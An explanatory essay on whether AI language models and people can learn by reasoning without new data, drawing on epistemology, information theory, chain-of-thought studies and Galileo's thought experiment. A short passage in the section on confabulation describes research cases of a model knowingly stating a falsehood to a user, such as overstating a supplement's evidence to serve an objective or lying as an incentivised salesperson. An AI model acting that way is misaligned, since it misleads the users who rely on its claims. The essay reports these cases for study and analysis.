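# Can an AI gain knowledge by reasoning alone, without new data?

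## What does it mean to learn something without new data?

Most learning starts with something outside the learner, such as a sight, a measurement or another person's word. Yet people also seem to learn by thinking alone. A child asked what has one eye but cannot see can work out that the answer is a needle. Scientists do something similar in thought experiments, where they work through an imagined situation to reach a conclusion, often about the real world. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019), calls this learning by thinking, which means gaining knowledge through explanation, simulation, analogy or reasoning, without new observations. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, can now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether they can learn this way too.

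A later review, Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), opens with a simple example. A user asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, whether 420 is 60% of 700. The model answered no. It then multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420, and wrote that its first answer had been a mistake and the correct answer was yes. After the question, its only new input was the text it was producing itself.

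In one sense the model gained nothing, since whatever it needed for the multiplication it had before the user typed a word. In another sense it plainly gained something, because it finished with a correct answer where it had started with a wrong one. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised the same difficulty about thought experiments in 1964: how can someone who relies only on familiar data arrive at new knowledge of nature? (Lombrozo's own answer, in brief, is that thinking turns information the mind already holds into a form that it can use.)

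### Data, knowledge and confabulation

New data is information that reaches a reasoner from outside during the episode in question, such as an observation, a document, a measurement or a correction. Reasoning without new data still draws on earlier data, as when GPT-4 does arithmetic it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. A question can also supply new information. Lombrozo considers whether this happens in her own experiments, where asking people to explain something may hint that there is something worth finding. Follow-up studies that controlled for the hint suggest that it does not account for the results. The problem is more obvious with language models, since asking a model whether it is sure already gives it information.

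Here, a model's belief is a claim that the model states and relies on in later steps, whether or not the model is conscious. The product 420 counts as a belief because GPT-4 wrote it down and based its final answer on it.

Knowledge is a true belief reached by a process that reliably yields true beliefs on questions of that kind. The reliability requirement excludes beliefs that are true by luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know that it would. Multiplication, unlike William's guess, would also have given the right answer for 430, or for 58%.

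Philosophers call this approach reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Frank Ramsey had already held that knowledge is belief that is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process when Alvin Goldman built a theory of justified belief on a similar idea in 1979. Goldman did not specify exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true, only that it must be well above half. In his theory, even a logically flawless inference justifies its conclusion only if the beliefs it starts from are already justified.

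Internalists reject reliabilism because they hold that justification depends wholly on states within the thinker. No analysis of knowledge has won general agreement, and philosophers also dispute whether a machine can, strictly speaking, know anything. But reliabilism is useful for comparing people with machines, because we can count how often a process gets things right without first settling what, if anything, running it feels like.

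A confabulation is a fluent, confident claim made without the support that would make it reliable, and without intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of human memory, where it refers to filling gaps in one's knowledge with false stories while remaining highly confident in them (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026). According to the same paper, one cause in language models is that the training text lacked the necessary information. A confabulated claim may turn out to be true, in which case it has the same standing as William's belief about the coin.

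On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar tells another person something he believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the wording alone doesn't show whether a model is confabulating or doing something closer to lying. A model tells a user that a certain supplement has strong clinical evidence as a treatment for anxiety. If the model lacks accurate information and has merely completed the sentence the way such sentences usually run, it has confabulated. If it has the negative evidence, and also an objective that the user's false belief would serve, the same sentence is much closer to a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "lying" only when the model knows the true answer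 and has an incentive to give a false one, for instance when it is told to act as a salesperson who must sell no matter what.

The last term, "checker", means a procedure separate from the reasoner that accepts or rejects a result, such as a proof checker, a program interpreter or the rules of a game. GPT-4 had no checker for its percentage and had to judge its own working. If a checker's verdict goes back to the reasoner during an episode, it counts as new data, because it comes from outside and the reasoner did not work it out for itself. This data can be very limited, though. A proof checker uses no observations of the world, and its verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules of logic.

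### How a language model holds information

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word, or piece of a word, it will produce next. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold much of what the text contained, from grammar to multiplication tables, though nobody can look up a fact in them as they would in a reference book. Developers then stop adjusting the weights and release the model.

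A language model writes its answer one word at a time, computing each word from all the text so far. A chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, therefore affects every later word, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. In the percentage example, GPT-4 said "no" before it had written out any multiplication. Once the text also contained the product, the correct answer very probably became the more likely continuation.

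Other procedures do change the weights. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Models use information in their weights quite differently from information in the prompt, the text they are given to respond to. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using small Qwen3 models and invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it is colder than −10 °C. When the fact was in the prompt, 91% of answers conveyed it, compared with 4% when it was not. The researchers then trained twenty such facts into the weights in sequence. When the training repeated the same statement of each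 fact, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when the training used 24 varied examples per fact. After repetitive training, the model also tended to recite a fact without being able to apply it. For example, it might repeat the melting rule but fail to conclude that a Zorvathine vessel could not hold liquid nitrogen.

### An answer, a note, a change in the weights

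The claim that a model learned from its own reasoning can mean any of three things, which differ greatly in how long the learning lasts.

It can mean that the model reached a new conclusion within one answer, as GPT-4 did. Such gains can be large. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, cite results on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with a method that let it branch, evaluate its partial attempts and abandon the poor ones. But the model's weights didn't change, so if a user had asked GPT-4 the percentage question in a new conversation, it would have been just as likely to begin with "no" as before. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish processes that generate candidate knowledge from processes that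 consolidate it so that it lasts.

Learning can also mean that the system saves its conclusion in notes outside the model and consults them next time. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), whose company makes a memory system of this kind, tested this in *Learning on the Job*. They gave models with fixed weights a set of customer-service tasks at a simulated bank and had them write down a lesson after each attempt. In one condition, run only on Mistral Large, the model was told only whether it had succeeded or failed. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times what it achieved with the bank's policy documents but no notes. In another condition, the model also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and the rate rose to 2.6 times. Because the feedback came from outside, this is not learning by thinking alone, but it shows that a system can improve without any change to its weights.

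Notes can also preserve mistakes. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines the logs of a much older model, GPT-3.5, which wrote a diagnosis after every failure in a simulated household. In one task, it had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All fourteen of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, and it kept acting on them even though the simulator restated the real task at every new attempt.

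It can also mean that developers trained the conclusion into the model's weights. This is called self-training when the training text, answers or scores come from the model itself. Only this kind of change makes the model behave differently without extra text in its context. But the Zorvathine experiments suggest that a model can be trained on something without learning it. The system in *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks for this. It removes an agent's notes on a skill from use only after the retrained model, working without them, comes close enough to the old model working with them.

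### Four varieties of learning by thinking

Lombrozo discusses four varieties, without claiming the list is complete, and draws a further distinction that cuts across them. Thinking is corrective when it exposes a flaw in what the learner already believed, and generative when it constructs something the learner did not have before. The percentage case is corrective, as is the case of people who are confident they understand a zipper until they try to explain how it works. They lose a false belief but don't necessarily learn how a zipper works.

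Explaining can also produce new knowledge. In an experiment that Lombrozo ran with a colleague, people studied pictures of eight robots in two categories. Body shape sorted six of the eight correctly, while a less conspicuous feature, whether the feet were flat or pointed underneath, sorted all of them. Participants who had to explain why each robot belonged in its category found the rule about feet significantly more often than a control group, even though they got no feedback on their explanations. But when there was no broad pattern to find, prompting people to explain made their learning worse. Explaining seems to make people favor broad patterns, which helps only when the material contains one. In a loosely parallel machine example, reinforcement-learning agents that learned to predict explanations along with the solutions to their tasks did better on relational and causal problems than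 agents that predicted solutions alone. The parallel is loose because those explanations came with the training tasks and so were themselves data.

Lombrozo's 2019 chapter describes a study of mental simulation by Schwartz and Black. They asked people to imagine a narrow and a wide cylindrical cup of equal height, filled with water to the same level, and to judge which one has to tilt further before it pours. Only 18.8% correctly chose the narrow cup. When participants closed their eyes and actually tilted the cups, with the water still imaginary, every one of them tilted the narrow cup further. Imagining the motion without moving was also more accurate than the explicit judgments, so the improvement did not depend entirely on physical movement. Some reinforcement-learning systems similarly use a representation of their environment to generate imagined experience, then train their rule for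 choosing actions on it.

Charles Darwin reasoned by analogy when he compared selective breeding with evolution in the wild and inferred that accidental variation, familiar from domestic animals, might also arise in nature. The nearest equivalent in machines is analogical prompting, in which a researcher asks a language model to invent and solve three to five relevant but diverse problems before solving the real one. This improved accuracy on mathematics and programming tasks, though not always by much. In most other experiments on analogy, researchers provide the analogy to the person or machine, so it is hard to tell how much the thinking contributed.

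Reasoning is the simplest way to learn something without new data. Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain campus car park should be avoided on Wednesdays, yet still drive there because they haven't connected the two facts. Connecting them leads to a new conclusion, which can change where the person drives. Language models are often better at solving problems when they work step by step than when they must answer immediately, and the advantage grows with the complexity of the problem.

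It is uncertain how deep the similarity between the human and machine cases goes. In a statement released by Cell Press, *Like humans, artificial minds can learn by thinking*, Lombrozo speaks only of "what looks like learning by thinking" in AI. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that imitating the steps by which people think a problem through is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. The percentage case is compatible with either view, since the multiplication was correct whatever we call the process.

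### What thinking can settle

The rules of arithmetic are enough to determine whether 420 is 60% of 700, just as axioms are enough to prove a theorem. Calculation alone can't establish when a particular letter arrived or how much a particular stone weighs, because these facts depend on how the world happens to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats knowing purely by thinking and knowing by observation as separate ways of knowing, and adds one that combines them.

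Much ordinary reasoning combines observation with inference. The driver's conclusion about the car park is about the world, but the driver can reach it without looking again because earlier observation supplied both premises. Reasoning alone can therefore settle a question only if the information the reasoner already holds determines the answer. If a model's weights contain the date of the letter, producing it is recall, and the model learns nothing new. If they contain neither the date nor anything that implies it, a longer chain of thought can at best narrow the guess.

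Scientific thought experiments fit this division badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), the thinker typically imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. Einstein, for example, imagined chasing a beam of light. He measured nothing, yet he was examining a theory of how light behaves, which seems like something only observation could settle. Either what Einstein already knew somehow determined the answer, or thought can reveal more about the world than the division allows.

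## Where could new knowledge come from if no new information arrives?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, implies that thinking can never add information about the world. This applies to any process that works only on stored information, from a person's train of thought to retraining a language model on its own writing. But information in this mathematical sense is not quite what we mean by knowledge.

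### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a letter arrived on one of eight days, all equally likely. The uncertainty about the date, called its entropy, is three bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the day. A postmark that rules out four of the days leaves two bits of uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the date. In general, the mutual information between X and Y is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has Y.

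The data processing inequality applies when X leads to Y and Y leads to Z. Here X is the fact in question, Y is the evidence about it, and Z is anything made from Y without going back to X. The inequality is I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Copying, summarizing or analyzing the postmark therefore can't yield more than one bit about the date. Adding random choices, such as dice rolls, wouldn't help either, because they have no connection with the letter.

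Now let Y be the weights of a language model whose training text narrowed the date to four days, and let Z be whatever the model writes about the letter. Two bits of uncertainty about the date remain on average, however long the text is. If developers then train the model on this text, the new weights depend on the old weights, the text and some random choices. The text and the random choices are linked to the date only through the old weights, so the two bits remain however many rounds of training there are. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to self-training in this way and concludes that a closed loop can't systematically increase a model's information about X. In practice the model usually loses some of this information, because samples are finite and training is approximate.

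The conclusion holds only while the model receives no new information from outside. If someone tells the model which of its guesses were right, or lets it read the sender's diary, Z no longer depends on Y alone, and the inequality no longer limits Z to what Y contained.

### A number and a coin

The number 8051 is 83 × 97, and no other pair of smaller whole numbers multiplies to give it, so the number completely determines these two factors. By Shannon's measure, the factors therefore have zero entropy for someone who has the number, and telling that person the factors conveys zero bits of information.

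Very few readers knew the factors, though. One way to find them is to divide 8051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, and the next, 83, divides it exactly. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. With either method, the reader learns the factors without receiving any new data.

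Shannon's measure gives zero here because it describes what an observer with unlimited time could infer and does not count the computation needed to infer it. The data processing inequality therefore limits what a reader could ever work out from the information in hand. It does not determine how much of that the reader has already worked out, and the reader can learn the rest by thinking.

Sometimes reasoning cannot help because nothing already known bears on the answer. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room, where the reader can neither see nor hear it. The mutual information between the result and everything the reader knows is zero, so it is also zero for anything the reader could compute from that knowledge. A language model could write a hundred pages about the coin's weight and the habits of the person tossing it, and its answer would still be right only half the time,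 whereas one look at the coin would supply the missing bit.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is skeptical of self-improving language models. It holds that no computation can create information about an external mechanism, but accepts that extra computation can improve access to information the inputs already contain. Some self-training results fit that description. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, without a teacher or checker, on text that models had generated without a prompt. Models could improve, but only when the text suited the model being trained, and a model's own text worked best. The researchers attribute the gains to training that amplifies what the model already knows.

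### The scandal of deduction

The same difficulty arises in logic. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. The less probable a sentence P is, the more it rules out, and its information in bits is −log₂ Pr(P). A logical truth has probability 1 and rules out nothing, so it carries zero bits. Whenever a conclusion follows from premises, the sentence "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a logical truth, so it also carries zero bits. This seems to imply that nobody can learn anything by deduction.

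In 1973, Jaakko Hintikka gave the name "scandal of deduction" to the problem of explaining in what sense deductive reasoning gives us new information, since logic and mathematics would have no point if it did not. Michael Dummett raised the same problem, arguing that if accepting the axioms already amounted to knowing the theorems, mathematics would merely be a matter of getting things down on paper.

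D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, review the classic answers to this question. Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a theorem never goes beyond the information in its postulates and is new only psychologically, because we hadn't noticed what we were committed to. John Norton's view that thought experiments only transform what is known is close to this. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Truth tables do this for simple arguments by listing every combination of true and false. But the table doubles in length with each extra statement, so an argument with 60 independent statements needs more than a billion billion rows. In richer logics, which use words such as "every" and "some" to describe things and their relations, no mechanical procedure can settle every case, however long it runs.

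Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish depth information from surface information. Depth information is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's kind, which deduction never increases, while surface information can be calculated and grows as a proof proceeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), however, this theory counts only some deductions as informative. Any deduction that a truth table could handle still adds no information, including the one whose table has a billion billion rows.

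D'Agostino and Floridi argue that the novelty comes from what they call virtual information, which a reasoner must assume temporarily although the premises don't contain it. For example, we might be told that a key is in either the drawer or the coat, and that both are in the house. To conclude that the key is in the house, we assume first that it is in the drawer and then that it is in the coat, though we were told neither. Harder arguments need assumptions nested inside other assumptions. D'Agostino and Floridi grade deductions by how deep this nesting must go, and they count only deductions that need no temporary assumptions as uninformative. This seems to me the most convincing of the replies, because it ties the novelty of a conclusion to the work needed to reach it.

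The same puzzle appears in standard formal theories of knowledge, where an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. Since 83 × 97 is 8051 in every possible situation, the agent automatically knows it, along with every other theorem and every consequence of what it knows. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks for an account of knowledge that lets people learn new things "without leaving their armchairs". He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591, but few can name the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content.

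Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor because they have a fast method only for multiplying. But a single question belongs to many families. Deciding whether a large number has smaller factors is usually hard, yet anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can answer at once. Aaronson doesn't think the theory of computation has solved the problem of omniscience, except in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

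### Information for a reasoner with limited time

If the trouble with Shannon's measure is that it assumes unlimited computation, one remedy is to build the limits into the measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this with a quantity they call V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods that a particular reasoner is able to use. They first define H_V(Y|X), the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The surprise at an outcome is −log₂ of the probability that the method gave it. The V-information from X to Y is the amount by which having X lowers this figure:

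I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose an analyst who can read but can't break ciphers intercepts an encrypted order that says either "advance" or "withdraw", with equal probability. Without the message, the analyst's best prediction is 50:50, and the average surprise is one bit. The surprise is still one bit with the encrypted message, so the message's V-information about the order is zero. Once a computer has decrypted the message, the analyst can predict the order with certainty, so the surprise is zero and the V-information is one bit. In the RSA cipher, which Xu and colleagues use as their example, the published key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the messages. The analyst can see the product but not its factors, like a reader who sees 8051 and hasn't worked out that it is 83 × 97.

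Xu and colleagues write that computation can create V-information, which violates the data processing inequality. This doesn't contradict Shannon, because V-information and mutual information measure different things. When V contains every possible method, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds again. If X and Y are independent, the V-information between them is zero whatever V contains, so by this measure too, reasoning alone reveals nothing about the coin in the next room.

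V-information requires us to choose something to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how much there is to learn from a body of data without choosing a task in advance. One of their motivating cases is AlphaZero, a 2018 program that reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure fit into a short program, so by the classical measures AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information.

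Epiplexity is defined using the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. The first term, the program's length in bits, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict, is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure a reasoner can learn within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that reasoner. The repeating pattern 010101 is low in both, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A long series of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn except that heads and tails are equally likely.

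Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the output had maximum entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 turned a random row into something with structure worth learning, so more computation does not always produce more insight.

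The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues found that models trained on chess games learned more structure when each game's final position came before the moves than when it came after. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position requires a better grasp of the board. They also point out that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. It doesn't guarantee truth either, since an elaborate and consistent fiction could also contain a lot to learn.

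### From one form to another

Lombrozo gives a similar explanation of learning by thinking, but starts from psychology. A mind can hold information in a form that some of its processes can use and others can't. She calls these limits the representation's accessibility conditions, and illustrates them with Roman and Arabic numerals. XIV and XV both end in V, but rewriting them as 14 and 15 lets someone tell from the last digit which is even. Similarly, rewriting 8051 as 90² − 7² lets anyone who remembers how to factor a difference of two squares find its factors.

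Lombrozo calls producing such a new form representational extraction. The premises of a deduction are explicit statements, but in other kinds of thinking a premise may be built into the process. When asked which way the last of three interlocking gears turns if the first turns clockwise, most people picture the gears moving and watch the result. Their experience of how solid objects push one another constrains the picture, even if they couldn't state it as a rule. Similarly, people tend to favor explanations with few unexplained causes, and this preference works like an unstated premise.

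Habits can contain information too. Lombrozo describes a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on because the rest of the family does. When asked why, the child says there might be spiders. If spiders are the reason for the family's habit, the child has learned something true about the world by making sense of their own behavior. If the habit were a superstition, the same process would have produced a false belief.

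Lombrozo cautions that changing the form of information doesn't make it true, and even a valid deduction can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. We can expect explanation or simulation to be somewhat reliable only to the extent that evolution, experience or, for AI, deliberate design has shaped the process to reflect the world accurately.

### Why intermediate steps help a language model

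Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give a more exact account for language models. They start from the idea that experience is local. A person sees what is nearby, and a document usually covers a few closely related topics. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps no page describes the climate of "the capital of France." A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections that were common in its training text instead of one that was rare or absent.

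The same thing works with probabilities. Let A be heavy snow overnight, B the closure of a mountain road, and C a late flour delivery at a bakery. A new baker has lived in the valley long enough to know that the road closes after 90% of heavy snowfalls. From the bakery's records, the baker also knows that deliveries are late 80% of the time when the road is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. Nobody has ever compared snowfall with deliveries. If snow affects deliveries only by closing the road, the baker can add up the two routes to a late delivery:

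P(C given A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The baker now has a figure that nobody has observed, but it depends on the condition about the road. If snow also delayed the miller, the delivery might be late even when the road was open. The figure of 0.73 would then be too low, and the baker could not discover this from the arithmetic alone.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for a simplified learner trained only on neighboring pairs in a chain of variables, reasoning through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating the answer directly. They call the difference a reasoning gap. In the proof, the learner assigns even odds to any pair it has never seen together, and its estimates for neighboring pairs are also biased somewhat toward even odds. Chaining helps despite these errors. If each of the baker's three figures were a tenth of the way toward 0.5, they would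 be 0.86, 0.77 and 0.14, and the chained estimate would be about 0.68, which is still far closer to 0.73 than a guess of 0.5.

To test the idea on language models, the researchers built ten artificial worlds, each a network of 100 variables that influenced one another and had values of 0 or 1. They trained a small model from scratch on a million samples from each world. In the main condition, each sample showed only a cluster of nearby variables in the network. In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. The model had to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the value of the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

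Generating intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate when the training samples were local. Variables the model chose worked about as well as the ideal ones the researchers chose, while irrelevant ones did not help. In 70% of cases, the model's own steps included enough variables to capture all the influence of the first variable on the second. When the researchers instead grouped largely unrelated variables, that share dropped to 34%, and the models mostly relied on how common each value was overall because they had no reliable links to chain together. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, reasoning gave no substantial advantage over a direct answer.

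Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. A model with local data was trained on about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and then answered by reasoning. A model that saw almost everything at once, including the test pairs, needed about 650 million tokens before its direct answers were as good. But the advantage came from averaging several chains of reasoning. With only one or two, the estimates were worse than direct answers, because each chain relied on particular values that might be wrong.

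These were small models in simple worlds, and the researchers deliberately selected networks with strong links, since otherwise there would have been little for reasoning to recover. But they knew that the model had never seen the two variables together, so its improved estimates couldn't have been recall. It is harder to rule out recall in a commercial model, because nobody can search all of its training text for a given connection.

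### The boundary

When premises and stored experience don't determine an answer, they can still make one probable, as the baker's two sets of observations do. Reasoning alone can't go further than that. If the baker wants to know whether the flour was late this morning, reasoning gives a probability of 0.73, and improving on that estimate requires looking at the loading bay.

It is hard to tell in practice which questions can be answered by reasoning alone. Nobody has a list of everything their experience implies, so a person who fails to answer a question by thinking often can't tell whether they need new information or more thought. This is hardest to judge for questions about how nature works, because much of the relevant experience may never have been put into words.

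## Did Galileo discover how bodies fall without looking?

Philosophers who disagree about thought experiments often argue over a short passage on falling bodies in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638). Galileo imagines a cannon ball and a musket ball tied together with string to argue against Aristotle's theory of fall. His argument shows that a falling body's speed can't both depend on its weight alone and increase with it. Establishing the correct theory, that all bodies fall alike, also requires a fact about gravity that people learned by experiment.

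### Two balls and a string

*Two New Sciences* is a conversation among Salviati, who mostly speaks for Galileo; Simplicio, who defends Aristotle; and Sagredo, an open-minded amateur. They take Aristotle to mean that a body falls through a given medium at a speed proportional to its weight, so a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. In the passage reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, Sagredo says he has tested this and found that a cannon ball of one or two hundred pounds, dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 meters), lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati replies that he can prove without further experiment that a heavier body falls no faster than a lighter one, provided both are of the same material.

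Suppose heavier bodies do fall faster, and the cannon ball falls at a speed of 8 and the musket ball at 4 (the numbers Galileo uses for two stones). If the balls are tied together, the musket ball should slow the cannon ball down and the cannon ball should speed the musket ball up, so the pair should fall at some speed between 4 and 8. But the pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so according to the theory it should fall faster than 8. It can't do both, so the theory is wrong.

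El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, describes the conflict using terms from the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler. Weight is additive, meaning that the weight of the pair is the sum of the two weights, while speed is mediative, meaning that the speed of the pair lies between the two speeds. A mediative property can't be directly proportional to an additive one.

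The contradiction only refutes the theory that speed is proportional to weight. The constructive step is to conclude that heavy bodies, light bodies and the two tied together all fall at the same speed. That conclusion doesn't follow from the contradiction, though it looks obvious, because many other theories are also consistent with speed not being proportional to weight.

The conclusion does follow if speed depends only on weight. Two one-pound balls then fall side by side, and a string between them stays slack. Tied together, they form a two-pound body that falls as fast as a one-pound body, and adding more balls extends the result to heavier bodies. (In 1553, Giovanni Battista Benedetti had imagined two equal bricks, first separate and then attached.) In *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996), John Norton identified the hidden assumption that only weight matters. Without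 it, the last step looks like "a clumsy fudge or a stumble," in words that El Skaf quotes.

### A law seen in the mind's eye

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, gives Galileo's argument far more credit. He thinks Galileo gained a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on observation, because people who moved from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's used no new data, and what they came to believe isn't a truth of logic. How fast bodies fall could have depended on their color, with red ones falling faster than blue. Galileo's argument wouldn't refute that theory, because tying two red balls together doesn't produce anything redder.

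Weight is an extensive property, which means it adds up when bodies are joined. Two 50-kilogram bodies make one 100-kilogram body. Color and temperature are intensive properties and don't add up this way, so joining two bodies at 50 degrees doesn't make one at 100 degrees. Brown points out that Galileo's argument also works for any other extensive property, such as height or volume. He thinks a result this general can't have come from empirical premises, because it goes too far beyond anything we have experienced.

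The generality has a simpler explanation. If one quantity averages when things are combined and another adds, the two can't be proportional. This is mathematics, and it would hold for prices or populations too. Only the premise that tied bodies fall at an intermediate speed concerns nature, and it is much less mysterious, since everyone has seen something slow drag on something fast.

Brown also has to explain how anyone could perceive a law of nature. He starts from the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that mathematicians have something like perception of mathematical objects, even though these are abstract and can't be seen or touched. Brown adopts a theory of laws from David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley. On this theory, a law is a connection between properties, such as being a raven and being black, and not merely a regularity among the ravens we happen to find. In Tooley's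 version, the properties exist outside space and time. If people can perceive some abstract things, and laws are abstract, then perhaps people can perceive laws too, and thought experiments may be how they do it. Brown thinks this kind of perception is fallible, as eyesight is.

Each step depends on a disputed theory, and Brown acknowledges that he can't defend either at length in his essay. Even if both theories are true, it follows only that perceiving a law is possible. His argument that Galileo did so still depends on there being no ordinary explanation.

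### An argument in disguise

Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, and that whatever they teach us about the world comes from premises we had already learned from experience. He divides this view into a thesis about justification and a thesis about discovery.

Norton's thesis about justification is that we can reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that its outcome deserves belief only as far as this argument supports it. The argument may be deductive, inductive or informal. His evidence is that he has reconstructed many thought experiments from the physical sciences, including some that other philosophers offered as counterexamples, and has found none that he could not turn into an argument.

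The bolder thesis, about discovery, is that a person who conducts a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, perhaps in abbreviated form and without noticing some of the premises. Norton argues that if thought experiments never establish more than arguments can, the best explanation is that they are arguments. Similarly, if a clairvoyant's pronouncements about us never went beyond what is in our high school yearbook, we would suspect that the clairvoyant had read it.

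Brown answers that a successful reconstruction doesn't show how people reached the conclusion. Someone could reconstruct every judgment about which of two people is bigger by counting the molecules in each, and the count might agree every time, but we make these judgments by looking at people's shapes.

Brown also gives a mathematical example, in which a drawing can convince us that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n²/2 + n/2. The drawing is a staircase of unit squares, with one square in the first row, two in the second and so on. A diagonal line cuts it into a large triangle with area n²/2 and n leftover half-squares with total area n/2. The usual proof uses mathematical induction, which shows that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the drawing, about half say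 yes and the rest insist they don't. But even for those who don't, the drawing could still contain an argument about areas.

Brown's most ambitious example is Christopher Freiling's argument against the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about how many points there are on a line. If the conjecture is true, mathematicians can put the points in an order in which only countably many (no more than there are whole numbers) come before any given point. A random dart has zero probability of landing in so small a set. Yet if we throw two darts, one will always hit a point that comes before the other's. Brown takes this as a refutation of the conjecture. He argues that the refutation can't be a deduction from the accepted axioms of set theory, because those axioms neither prove nor disprove the conjecture. Norton replies in *On Thought Experiments* (2004) that Freiling's argument is an analogy with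 the thin wires on a real dartboard, and that it fails anyway. Brown concedes that only a minority of mathematicians have accepted the argument, so it can't settle the dispute about Galileo.

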